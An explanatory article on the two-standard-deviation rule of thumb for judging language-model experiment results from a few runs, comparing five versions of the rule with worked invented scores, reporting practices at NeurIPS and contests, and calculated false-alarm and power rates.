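# The two-standard-deviation rule for comparing language models on a handful of runs

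## What the two-standard-deviation rule is

The two-standard-deviation rule is a rule of thumb for judging whether a change has made a real difference to test scores in experiments with language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. The change might be rewording the instructions (the prompt), adjusting a training setting or swapping one model for another. Scores vary a little even when nothing is changed, because both training and answering involve chance. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment a few times, often about five, and calculate the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they scatter. They call the change real only if the score has moved by more than twice the standard deviation.

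At least five different calculations go under that name, and on the same ten scores they can give opposite verdicts.

### The decision and the runs behind it

A researcher has made one change to a system and must decide whether to keep it. The baseline is the system without the change, and the variant is the system with it. The researcher scores both on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. The score might be the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each complete repetition of the experiment is a run, and the researcher might have five runs of the baseline and five of the variant.

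Cost keeps the number of runs small. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) studies models that edit software on their own. Running everything three times would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500, so the team repeated only a selection. Training from scratch costs more. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) calls retraining every configuration at every model size "prohibitive at pretraining cost", and its team checked only one size, with four runs per model.

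Runs of the same system differ mainly in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Each run yields one score and counts as one data point, however many questions the benchmark has. In the tutorial *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) warns computer science students against treating a million network packets simulated in one run as a million independent observations.

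The word "run" has two meanings here. In a training run, the researcher trains a model from scratch, or trains an existing model further, and then tests it. In an evaluation run, the same model answers the questions again without further training. Repeated training runs show training noise, which comes from such things as the initial weights and the order of the data. Repeated evaluation runs show sampling noise, which occurs because a model usually picks each next word partly at random. Five evaluation runs of one trained model therefore give no information about how a second training run would have turned out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that the standard deviations for its comparison models, which were downloaded already trained, reflect only sampling noise.

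The choice of questions also adds error, because another set of equally good questions would have produced a different score. Neither kind of repetition reveals this question noise. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured both this variation and the variation from the model itself on multilingual tasks and found that neither was negligible. Studies also differ in how much of the randomness a "training seed" covers. For *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), the researchers trained a small language model five times with different initial weights but the same data seed, whereas the looped-transformer team changed the weights and the data order together.

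### The basic quantities, on ten invented scores

The following invented scores are for five runs of a baseline and five of a variant on a benchmark marked out of 100.

- Baseline: 71.2, 72.4, 70.8, 73.0, 71.6
- Variant: 73.4, 72.6, 74.4, 73.0, 73.6

The mean is the average score: 71.8 for the baseline and 73.4 for the variant, a gap of 1.6 points. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of single runs from their mean. For the baseline, the squared distances from 71.8 add up to 3.20, and dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives an SD of 0.89. The variant's SD is 0.68. The divisor is 4, one less than the number of runs, because the mean is calculated from the same five scores and so sits slightly too close to them. Statisticians call the result the sample SD. Dividing by 5 instead would give the baseline an SD of 0.80.

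The standard error (SE) is the typical error of a mean, whereas the SD measures the scatter of single runs. The SE equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it is 0.89/√5 = 0.40 for the baseline and 0.30 for the variant. Adding runs shrinks the SE but only makes the estimate of the SD more accurate. The SE of the difference between the two means is √(0.40² + 0.30²) = 0.50, which is less than the sum of the two SEs, 0.70, because the errors in the two means sometimes cancel.

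A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For the baseline mean, it runs from 70.7 to 72.9. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the variant changed nothing. A standard t-test, which compares the gap with its SE, gives a p-value of about 0.013 for the invented gap.

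A decision rule can raise a false alarm, declaring a difference when the variant changes nothing, or it can miss a real difference. By convention, researchers try to hold the false alarm rate to 5%. A rule's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and higher power requires more runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that if an agent's score has an SD of 1.5 points, a researcher needs about 9 evaluation runs on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and about 36 for a 1-point gain. For training runs, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power requires about 11 seeds on each side.

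### Where the 2 comes from

Many measurements follow the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which values near the mean are common and distant ones are rare. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations (SD) of its mean. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) rounded 1.96 to 2 and called it a convenient limit for judging whether a deviation is significant. He calculated that chance alone would produce a deviation of more than 2 SD about once in 22 trials.

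According to *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance*, Fisher's two-standard-deviation convention restated a custom from around 1900, when scientists measured deviations in units of the "probable error". Half of all observations lie within one probable error of the mean, which is about 0.67 SD, so three probable errors are almost exactly two SDs.

The 95% figure assumes that the researcher knows the true mean and the true SD, but a researcher with five runs has to estimate both from the same five scores. William Gosset, writing as "Student", warned in *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908) that the fewer the experiments, the larger the error in the SD itself, until judgements that rest on it "may become altogether misleading". For three training runs, *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives a 95% interval for the true SD of 0.52 to 6.3 times the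 sample SD. The same calculation for five runs gives 0.60 to 2.9 times. The invented baseline has a sample SD of 0.89, so its true SD could be anywhere between about 0.54 and 2.6. The 95% figure also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, and five runs are too few to show whether they do.

Student's solution was a table of larger multipliers for small samples. The modern multiplier for the mean of five runs is 2.78, compared with 1.96 from the normal curve, and the baseline interval of 70.7 to 72.9 uses the larger value. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which examines tests for tools that analyze a model's inner workings, switches to Student's distribution because its SDs come from five repetitions. Student also mentioned that one could repeat an experiment many times to estimate the SD, then reuse that SD for later short series. Machine-learning researchers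 who measure a "noise floor" for their baseline follow the same idea, though often with only three to five runs.

### Five calculations under one name

Papers describe all of the calculations below in terms of two standard deviations. The wording is defensible each time because a standard error is itself the standard deviation (SD) of a mean or of a difference between means. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sets its threshold at about twice the SD of the difference between two runs, which is larger than the SD of the runs themselves. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, count gains "beyond twice their seed spread" among models of brain recordings, but it is unclear from that phrase alone whether the spread is that of single runs, means or differences.

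| Version | The change counts as real if | In the invented example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run | one variant run lies outside the baseline mean ± 2 SD | band from 70.0 to 73.6 | yes for two of the five variant runs |
| Means | the difference between the means exceeds 2 SD of the baseline runs | 1.6 against 1.79 | no |
| Overlap | the two bands of mean ± 2 SD do not overlap | 70.0 to 73.6 and 72.0 to 74.8 | no |
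| Standard-error | the difference between the means exceeds 2 SE of that difference | 1.6 against 1.00 | yes |
| Paired | the mean of the seed-by-seed differences exceeds 2 SD of those differences | 1.6 against a threshold that depends on the pairing | no or yes |

The single-run version suits someone who has run the baseline five times and can run each new idea only once. Whether an idea passes then depends on its seed. Of the five variant runs, the one at 74.4 lies clearly outside the band, the one at 73.6 lies outside by about a hundredth of a point, and the other three fall inside. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that run long series of experiments, uses a similar rule. The system treats any gain of up to 2 SD over the current best program as possible noise and accepts it only if a rerun with a second seed confirms it. Both sides of this comparison are single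 scores that vary by chance, so the gap between two runs of identical code has an SD √2 (about 1.41) times that of one run. A threshold of 2 SD is therefore only about 1.4 SE of the gap.

The means version has the opposite mismatch, because it compares a gap between averages with the scatter of single runs, and averages scatter less. With five runs on each side and equal SDs, the SE of the difference is 0.63 SD, so a threshold of 2 SD amounts to more than 3 SE. The outcome also depends heavily on an imprecise estimate of the SD. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on growing amounts of data. A change of 2.9 points counted as noise because the SD was 1.59, while a smaller change of 2.2 points passed because the SD was 0.73. Each of those SDs came from two training runs.

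The result can also depend on which SD the researcher uses. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), on models of droplet shapes, pools the SDs of both sides. For the invented scores, the pooled SD is 0.79 and the threshold is 1.59, so the gap of 1.6 passes after all. If the researcher uses the baseline's SD but divides by 5 instead of 4 when calculating it, the threshold is exactly 1.60, equal to the gap. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), on a small Spanish-language model, expresses the gap between two means as "2.3σ" (σ is the usual symbol for an SD), using only one side's SD.

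People usually apply the overlap version by eye, from a chart with error bars. It is very strict when the bars show 2 SD. If the SDs are equal, the means have to be 4 SD apart before the bars stop overlapping, which is more than 6 SE of the difference with five runs per side. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* explains why overlapping bars don't show that two methods are equivalent, using bars that show 95% limits of ±1.0. The methods differ significantly once the gap between them exceeds 1.41, but the bars overlap until the gap reaches 2. In informal polls, a large majority of scientists wrongly took overlapping bars to mean that the methods were equivalent.

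Charts from AI developers can lead readers into the opposite error. Arawjo complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that the bars typically show a single SE and often aren't clearly labeled. The invented example would look decisive on such a chart because its bars, from 71.4 to 72.2 and from 73.1 to 73.7, don't overlap.

Only the standard-error version compares the gap between two models with the uncertainty in that gap. *ε-SegFormer* (2026), on models that outline structures in microscope images, reports an SD of 0.0065 between training runs. This gives an SE of 0.005 for the difference between two three-run means and 0.009 for the difference between two single runs. The paper treats differences above one SE as real, and notes that a threshold of about two SEs would be 0.011 for the three-run means and 0.018 for the single runs. For evaluation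 runs, *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in pictures, requires a gap of 1.96 × √2 SDs between two single runs.

Another "rule of eye" requires a gap of about three SEs between two means. This is roughly the same criterion, because it uses the SE of one mean instead of the SE of the difference. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* states the rule only for means of ten or more measurements. The means in the invented example have only five, so judging their gap of 3.2 SEs of the difference by this criterion still relies on a multiplier that Student showed to be too small.

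With paired runs, the rule applies to the differences between scores. If baseline and variant share a seed, and the seed gives both the same initial weights and data order, they share some of the luck, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (2026) defines its comparisons seed by seed. Suppose the invented runs share seeds in the order listed above. The differences are then 2.2, 0.2, 3.6, 0.0 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.6 and an SD of 1.50, so the change fails against a threshold of 3.0. If the runs instead share seeds in order of score, lowest with lowest and so on, the mean difference is still 1.6, but the SD of the differences falls to 0.28, and the change passes easily.

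Each side has the same mean and SD in both cases, so a table that gives only those cannot distinguish them. The transformer-width study could report only the separate SDs for its largest experiment, so it did not claim that any of its methods was significantly better.

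## How the rule appears in papers and competitions

Most papers that introduce a benchmark for language models compare scores without any measure of uncertainty, so readers cannot apply any version of the two-SD rule to them. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 such papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The team used a keyword search, an automatic filter and manual checks to select the 445 from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024).

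The 16.0% is a rough figure. The team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and the two reviews agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The category also combines SDs over five seeds, confidence intervals over questions and formal tests, so the share of papers that ran a test may be much smaller. The survey leaves out papers that propose a better prompt or training method without a new benchmark, although their authors have the most reason to use the two-SD rule.

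In *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Varoquaux describes a survey in which authors reported how they use seeds. But papers on language-model benchmarks were rare at the time. Bean and colleagues' keyword search found only 14 candidate papers from 2018 and 2019 combined.

### What NeurIPS asks authors to state

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist on research practice (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors answer each question with yes, no or "not applicable". NeurIPS (2022) made a written justification optional. Under the 2026 *Paper Checklist*, authors who answer yes use the justification to point to the relevant section of the paper. Language-processing conferences use a similar form, which ACL Rolling Review based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

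The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about error bars. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), a critique of the checklist's growth, dates the "statistics creep" to 2023. That year, the question was whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds, or other information about statistical significance. In 2024 NeurIPS added detailed instructions, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reprints. Under these instructions, authors should state which source of variation the bars capture, such as the initial weights or the split between training and test data, and whether the bars show the SD or the SE. They should also explain how they calculated the bars and what they assumed about the distribution of errors.

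The NeurIPS instructions explicitly mention two-sigma error bars. One-sigma bars are acceptable if authors label them. If authors have not checked that the errors follow a normal distribution, NeurIPS prefers a two-sigma bar to a stated 96% confidence interval. A two-sigma bar does not imply a specific level of coverage. Authors should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For example, a model that averages 99% with an SD of 1 point would have a two-sigma bar reaching 101%.

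These reporting rules set neither a minimum number of runs nor a minimum size for a difference. An author can satisfy them with two-sigma bars based on either the SD or the SE, which for the invented baseline in the previous section means ±1.8 or ±0.8 points. The reader still has to compare the bars by eye, which amounts to the overlap version of the rule. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a review of studies that use language models to screen scientific literature, also recommends that authors who report confidence intervals make clear which population and which hypotheses the intervals apply to.

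Authors can also answer no and explain why. The team behind *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to do machine-learning research, lacked the resources to repeat full training runs. It noted that evaluation was consistent across reruns, but rerunning the evaluation of a finished model measures only sampling noise. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reports each method's average and best result over three training seeds, without error bars. The best of three normally distributed scores is on average 0.85 SD above the mean, so reporting the best result helps methods with noisier training more.

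### Three protocols from 2026

Some teams state an exact threshold. The table compares three of these thresholds, all converted into SDs of a single run. The last column shows what each threshold would be if the team had used Student's multiplier for the same significance level.

| Study | Version | Runs compared | Runs behind the SD | Threshold | With Student's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
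| Multilingual tokenizers | standard-error | one training run against one | 12, across five tokenizers | 2.83 SD | 3.34 SD |
| Droplet shapes (not a language model) | means | three training runs against three | the same six | 2.00 SD | 2.27 SD |
| Coding agents | single-run | one evaluation run against three | the three baseline runs | 1.90 SD | 3.37 SD |

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* compares 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into the units a language model reads, using 123 trained models. The models are scored in bits per byte, where lower means better text prediction. The researchers repeated the training for only five tokenizers and pooled the five SDs, giving more weight to tokenizers with more seeds. Each of the five had only two to four runs, so the pooled SD is steadier than any one of theirs, but the method assumes that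 training noise is about the same for all 54 tokenizers.

For the average over 31 languages, the pooled SD was 0.0012 bits per byte, so the threshold is about 0.0034, or 2.83 times the SD. The factor is 2 × √2 because both sides of the comparison are single runs.

For individual languages, the team used a much looser rule, requiring only that a difference exceed one SD of a single run. Two training runs of the same tokenizer would differ by that much about half the time. The team called such differences "larger than seed variation" and used "larger than run-to-run variation" for those that passed the higher threshold. A reader could take both phrases to mean the same standard of evidence.

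The SD also covers only part of the noise. The seeds changed the initial weights but not the order of the training data. For 16 of the 24 languages in a grammar test, the variation between seeds was smaller than the error from the limited number of test items, so a threshold based on seeds alone would be too low. The team also cannot reuse one SD for every kind of score. Across a larger set of 214 languages, most of them absent from the training data, the SD for a single language was about six times as large as for the 31 training languages.

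*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* studies models that compress the outlines of ink droplets into a few numbers. The researchers trained every model with three seeds and called a difference significant only if it exceeded twice the pooled SD, a rule they said they applied "without exception". Two SDs equal 2.45 SEs of the difference with three runs per side, and more than 3 SEs with five. The rule is therefore more lenient with fewer runs, even though fewer runs make the SD less reliable.

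The study's main result clearly passes the threshold under any version of the rule. Without the component under test, the model's score for grouping similar shapes was 0.063 ± 0.059, close to chance. Adding the component raised it to 0.781 ± 0.049, a gap of 13 pooled SDs.

Published numbers do not always match the stated rule. One team compared four methods of filling in the shapes between filmed frames. One method had the lowest error for all three models, but the team declared no winner on the grounds that no gap exceeded twice the pooled SD. For one of the models, the leading method had an error of 0.114 ± 0.003 and another method had 0.136 ± 0.007, a gap of about four pooled SDs.

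Elsewhere the researchers compared a two-dimensional with a five-dimensional version of the model and reported a gap of 1.6 SDs, between errors of 0.120 ± 0.001 and 0.136 ± 0.010. Dividing by the pooled SD gives about 2.3, which would count as significant. They got 1.6 by dividing by the SD of a difference between two single runs, which is √2 times larger. Although they stated their rule carefully, they may not have noticed that they had switched calculations.

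The droplet researchers acknowledge that three seeds can rule out only a large effect. The same caution applies to *Three-Phase Transformer*, which reports that two designs of a 123-million-parameter model were "statistically indistinguishable" in a three-seed sweep. The paper concludes that there is no single best number of groups for dividing the model's internal signals.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* evaluates agents that fix software bugs. The researchers ran each of eight baseline settings three times and used the SD of those runs as a "noise floor". They then tested 24 combinations of a setting with a cost-saving method, running 15 of them once and nine three times. This took 66 runs in total, instead of the 96 needed to run everything three times.

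A single run passes if it differs from the baseline mean by at least 1.90 SD. This threshold is 1.645, the normal curve's multiplier for a one-sided 5% test, times √(1 + 1/3), a factor that accounts for the noise in both the new run and the mean of three baseline runs. In the most stable setting, the share of solved tasks has to change by at least 1.65 percentage points. In the noisiest, where three identical runs solved 60%, 64% and 56% of tasks, it has to change by at least 7.6 points.

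The weak point is the SD estimate. The researchers calculate that an SD from three runs has a typical error of about 52%, but their multiplier, 1.645, assumes the SD is known. Student's t multiplier for three runs is 2.92. As a safeguard, they checked that every single-run result they had accepted would still pass if the noise were 1.5 times larger. That raises the threshold to 2.85 SD, which is still below the 3.37 SD that Student's multiplier would require.

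The protocol also assumes that a cost-saving method does not make the agent's results more variable. The researchers checked this on the nine repeated combinations. In eight, the extra noise was no larger than chance could explain. In the ninth, the SD of the cost was 2.4 times the baseline's, so they used the larger SD for that combination. They gave no verdicts on how often the agents repeated wasteful actions, because those counts varied far more between runs than the costs did.

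None of these three papers shows how often its verdicts were wrong, because that would require knowing which changes truly had an effect. The coding-agent researchers come closest. They added up the probability that each of their 13 accepted cost effects would change direction if they repeated the study, which gave 0.06 expected reversals. But they used the same noise floors and normal curve as they did for the verdicts, so an SD that is too small would also make this estimate too low. Most errors of the opposite kind are missing from published papers, because a researcher who abandons a real improvement that fell short of the threshold usually doesn't publish it.

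### Contests that require a test

Two public contests for training language models have stricter written rules. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small model to a target loss, a measure of prediction error, in the shortest time. They must submit enough training logs to show with p below 0.01 that their mean loss meets the target. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI's contest for very small models, a new entry must improve the loss by 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) with p below 0.01.

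The requirement guards against seed hacking, which means rerunning an unchanged program with new seeds until one run does well. If a program's true mean loss is one SD worse than the target, each training run has a 16% chance of meeting the target by luck, and ten runs have an 82% chance of producing at least one success. A rule that required only one log would probably let that program into the record table. Testing the mean of several runs removes most of the advantage, provided that entrants submit every run. Entrants who leave out unlucky logs, or keep adding runs until p falls below 0.01, can still get a weak program accepted.

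A program needs more runs when it beats the target by a smaller margin. In a one-sided t-test, the mean of three training runs has to beat the target by 4.0 SD to reach p below 0.01, the mean of five by 1.7 SD, and the mean of ten by 0.9 SD. A program that truly beats the target by one SD needs about 13 runs to have an 80% chance of passing, and one that beats it by half an SD needs about 43.

Speedrun entries are designed to train quickly, which makes that many runs feasible. Evaluating coding agents is more expensive. The $7,500 estimate for 96 runs is about $78 per run, so running all 32 combinations in that study 13 times would cost about $32,500.

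## How often the rule is wrong with five runs

The error rates of each version of the rule can be calculated without experiments on a language model. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed, runs are independent, and the variant's scores vary as much as the baseline's. Real scores break these assumptions to some degree, so the rates describe the rule under good conditions. They apply to both training runs and evaluation runs, but they account only for the noise present in those runs.

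The false alarm rates below count errors in both directions. A researcher who acts only on gains faces half of each rate.

### How little five runs reveal about the SD

Every version of the rule uses a sample SD in place of the true one. For normal scores, the sample variance (the SD squared) varies around the true variance in a known way that depends only on the degrees of freedom, the number of scores that can still vary once the mean is fixed. The five differences from the mean add to zero, so any four determine the fifth, and five runs give 4 degrees of freedom.

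Because of this variation, the true SD may lie anywhere from 0.60 to 2.87 times a sample SD from five runs. The range narrows slowly with more runs. *Confidence interval of a standard deviation*, a help page from the statistics software company GraphPad, gives a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.83 times the sample SD for ten runs and 0.84 to 1.25 times for 50.

Small samples also tend to make the SD look too small. An SD from five runs is below the true value 59% of the time and less than half the true value 9% of the time. On average it is about 6% too low, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on comparing programs that learn by trial and error. The variation between estimates matters more than this average bias, because an estimate that falls below the average by a typical amount is 40% too low. A researcher who plans an experiment around such an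 estimate might choose 7 runs per model when 17 are needed.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, show the same weakness in real training runs. They trained nine language models to recognize made-up answers, using four sizes of training set, and repeated each of the 36 combinations, or recipes, 59 times. They then tested a rule that resembles the single-run version. A recipe passes if its mean score minus 2 SD is at least 0.70, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Based on five runs, 16 of the 36 recipes passed, compared with 11 based on all 59.

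Some recipes usually work well but occasionally do no better than guessing, so their scores are far from normally distributed. In one recipe, 12 of the 59 runs scored below 0.70. Five runs picked at random from those 59 have a 31% chance of including none of the 12, which would make the recipe appear to have a high mean and a tiny SD.

### From the normal curve to Student's t distribution

The effect of an uncertain SD on the false alarm rate is easiest to see in the single-run version of the rule. Suppose a researcher has five baseline runs and one run of a variant that changes nothing.

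If the researcher knew the true mean and SD, the new run would fall outside the ±2 SD band 4.6% of the time. But the baseline mean is estimated from five runs, so it has an error of its own. The difference between the new run and that mean has 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 times the variance of a single run, so its SD is √1.2 = 1.10 times as large. The edge of the band is therefore only 2/√1.2 = 1.83 of these larger SDs away, and the false alarm rate rises to 6.8%, even if the true SD is known.

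The SD is also an estimate. If the sample SD is half the true value, the band is half as wide as it should be, and 36% of unchanged runs fall outside it. If the sample SD is one and a half times the true value, only 0.6% do. Bands that are too narrow add many more false alarms than bands that are too wide remove. Averaged over all possible sample SDs, the false alarm rate is 14.2%, or about one in seven comparisons.

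Student's t distribution does this averaging. It describes an estimate's error divided by its estimated SE instead of its true SE. The curve looks like the normal curve but has heavier tails, which get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. About 4.6% of the normal curve lies beyond ±2, compared with 8.1% of the t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom and 11.6% with 4. Keeping false alarms at 5% requires raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.306 at 8 degrees of freedom, according to a table from Oregon State University, and to 2.776 at 4.

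Correcting the average bias of the SD does not replace this adjustment. Dividing the sample SD by 0.94 to remove the 6% bias lowers the single-run version's false alarm rate only from 14.2% to 12.4%. A 95% band for one new run extends 2.776 × 1.095 = 3.04 SD on either side of the baseline mean. For the invented baseline, that band runs from 69.1 to 74.5 and contains all five variant runs.

### The false alarm rate of each version

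The same method works for the other versions of the rule. Dividing the threshold by the estimated standard error of the quantity being tested gives a t value, and the t distribution gives the chance of exceeding that value when nothing has changed.

In the means version, the difference between two five-run means has a standard error (SE) of √(2/5) = 0.63 standard deviations (SD), so the 2 SD threshold equals 3.16 SE. This version has 4 degrees of freedom because the SD comes only from the baseline. The standard-error version sets the threshold at 2 SE, which is a t value of 2, and has 8 degrees of freedom because it uses the scores from both models. In the paired version, the SE of the mean difference is the SD of the differences divided by √5, so the 2 SD threshold equals 4.47 SE.

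The overlap version requires the gap to exceed twice the sum of the two sample SDs, so its error rate depends on how similar the SDs are. When they are equal, the gap has to exceed 6.3 SE, which happens by chance in 0.02% of comparisons. When one is far larger than the other, the threshold drops towards 4.5 SE, and the rate rises to 0.2%. The average rate over all possible pairs of sample SDs is about 0.03%.

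| Version | t value, five runs | Degrees of freedom | False alarms, five runs | False alarms, three runs | Threshold for 5%, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run | 1.83 | 4 | 14.2% | 22.5% | 3.04 SD |
| Means | 3.16 | 4 | 3.4% | 13.4% | 1.76 SD |
| Overlap | 4.5 to 6.3 | 8 | about 0.03% | about 1% | bands of about ±0.75 SD |
| Standard-error | 2.00 | 8 | 8.1% | 11.6% | 2.31 SE |
| Paired | 4.47 | 4 | 1.1% | 7.4% | 1.24 SD of the differences |

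The number of runs is per side, except that the single-run version has only one variant run. With five runs, the false alarm rate of the most lenient version is several hundred times that of the strictest. No version has the 5% rate that the "two" in the name suggests. With three runs, the means version is much less conservative, because the SE of the difference is larger and the SD is much less reliable.

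Rules for reading error bars on charts are also less reliable with few runs. The 3-SE "rule of eye" produces false alarms 4.8% of the time with ten runs per side and 6.7% with five. Bars of ±1 SE are far more misleading. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, such a bar contains the true mean 68% of the time with large samples but only 58% with three values. With five runs, it does so 63% of the time, and readers who treat two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference get a false alarm about 21% of the time.

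When the bars show proper 95% confidence intervals, the rule errs in the opposite direction and is too strict. In simulations for *Contrasting Diversity Values*, such intervals failed to overlap in only about 0.5% of cases where the true means were equal. Using 84% intervals came closest to a test with a 5% false positive rate. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports a similar figure, a p-value of about 0.006 when two 95% intervals just touch.

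### Steadier estimates of the SD

Comparing one run of each system requires an even wider margin than the single-run version of the rule, because both scores are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calculates this margin for tests of interpretability tools, with the SD estimated from five repeats of each measurement. Two single scores have to differ by 3.93 SD to count as different at the 5% level, compared with 2.77 SD if the SD were known. On one of the steadier tests in the study, the threshold was 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 between two tools would not show that one was better. On one of the noisiest, the threshold was about 0.09.

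Studies can lower the false alarm rate by pooling the noise from several systems. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, the pooled SD has 7 degrees of freedom, so a threshold of twice the SD of the difference gives false alarms 8.6% of the time. The rate would have been 30% if the SD had been estimated from two training runs of one tokenizer.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which tests combinations of design choices in small language models, takes pooling further. The researchers trained one configuration five times and 15 others twice each. The five runs give 4 degrees of freedom and each pair adds one, for a total of 19. With 19 degrees of freedom, the true SD probably lies between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate, and a threshold of 2 SE has a false alarm rate of 6.0%.

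Before they had repeated runs, the same researchers estimated the noise from the spread of the measured effects, assuming that most effects were close to zero. That method gave an SE of 0.0102 nats for an effect measured with one seed. The repeated runs imply about 0.0018, less than a fifth as much. Pooling has its own risk, because it assumes that every configuration is equally noisy. The configurations also shared the same training data streams, so their errors may be correlated, and two seeds per configuration are too few to check.

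Using the normal multiplier with an SD estimated from very few runs can undo much of the benefit of a careful protocol. The coding-agent study set a threshold of 1.90 SD for a one-sided false alarm rate of 5%, but with 2 degrees of freedom the rate is 12%. Its check against 1.5 times as much noise lowers the rate to 6.6%.

### Welch's t-test

Student's original t-test assumes that both sides have the same true SD. A change to a prompt or a training setting can also make scores more or less variable, so in their tutorial Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which doesn't make this assumption.

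Let m₁ and m₂ be the two means, s₁ and s₂ the sample SDs, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. Write v₁ = s₁²/n₁ and v₂ = s₂²/n₂ for the squared SEs of the two means. Then

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

degrees of freedom ≈ (v₁ + v₂)² / (v₁²/(n₁ − 1) + v₂²/(n₂ − 1))

With five runs per side, the degrees of freedom range from 4 to 8. They are 8 when the two sample SDs are equal and approach 4 when one side is much noisier than the other, because nearly all the uncertainty then comes from that side's five runs.

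In the invented example, v₁ is 0.80/5 = 0.160 for the baseline and v₂ is 0.46/5 = 0.092 for the variant. The SE of the difference is √0.252 = 0.502, so t = 1.6/0.502 = 3.19. The degrees of freedom are 0.252² / (0.160²/4 + 0.092²/4), or about 7.5, and the p-value is about 0.014. Student's t-test, with 8 degrees of freedom, gives 0.013. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.43 to 2.77 points, so the data support an improvement but give only a rough estimate of its size.

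This gain failed the means version even though its p-value, 1.4%, is below that version's false alarm rate of 3.4%. The means version measures noise from the baseline's runs alone, and in this example the variant's runs varied less than the baseline's. Testing the same gap with only the baseline's SD gives a t of 2.83 with 4 degrees of freedom and raises the p-value to 4.7%.

Unequal noise can also make the means version unsafe. If the variant's true SD is twice the baseline's, the false alarm rate rises from 3.4% to 11.6%. If it is half the baseline's, the rate falls to 1.6%. The single-run version is affected more. When the variant is twice as noisy, 38% of its runs fall outside the baseline band even if its true mean is the same, so someone applying the rule would mistake a change in variability for a change in the mean score.

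Welch's test can still give false alarms. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five training runs on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and obtained a p-value of 0.031, even though both groups came from the same program with the same settings. A 5% test makes this error in about one in 20 such comparisons. A researcher who saw only the chart, with its barely overlapping intervals, would have had no reason to doubt the result.

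### How often real differences go undetected

A difference between the true means shifts the distribution of observed gaps. If the true difference is 2 SD, the typical gap between two five-run means is 3.16 SE, which is well above Student's multiplier of 2.31. If it is 1 SD, the typical gap is 1.58 SE, so the test detects the difference only if the observed gap happens to be larger than usual or the sample SDs happen to be small.

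Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured the power of several tests by drawing 10,000 pairs of samples from normal distributions. The table shows their results for the two t-tests alongside the power of each version of the rule under the same conditions.

| Rule, five runs per side | Finds a true difference of 1 SD | Finds a true difference of 2 SD |
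|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 28% | 79% |
| Welch's t-test | 27% | 77% |
| Standard-error version | 38% | 86% |
| Means version | 17% | 56% |
| Single-run version (one variant run) | 25% | 54% |
| Paired version, if the shared seeds remove no noise | 7% | 29% |
| Overlap version | under 1% | about 6% |

The standard-error version finds more real differences than either t-test only because it gives more false alarms. The overlap version almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses about 94% of differences as large as 2 SD. The paired version's figures are a worst case, because its power improves when runs that share a seed also share much of their random variation.

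The single-run version has reasonable power in the table, but its false alarm rate is 14.2%. Widening the band to ±3.04 SD lowers that rate to 5%, but the rule then detects a 2 SD difference only about 29% of the time. If the six runs are instead split equally, three for the baseline and three for the variant, Student's t-test detects the same difference 47% of the time. The unequal design still makes sense for a researcher with many ideas to test, because the same baseline runs can be reused for all of them.

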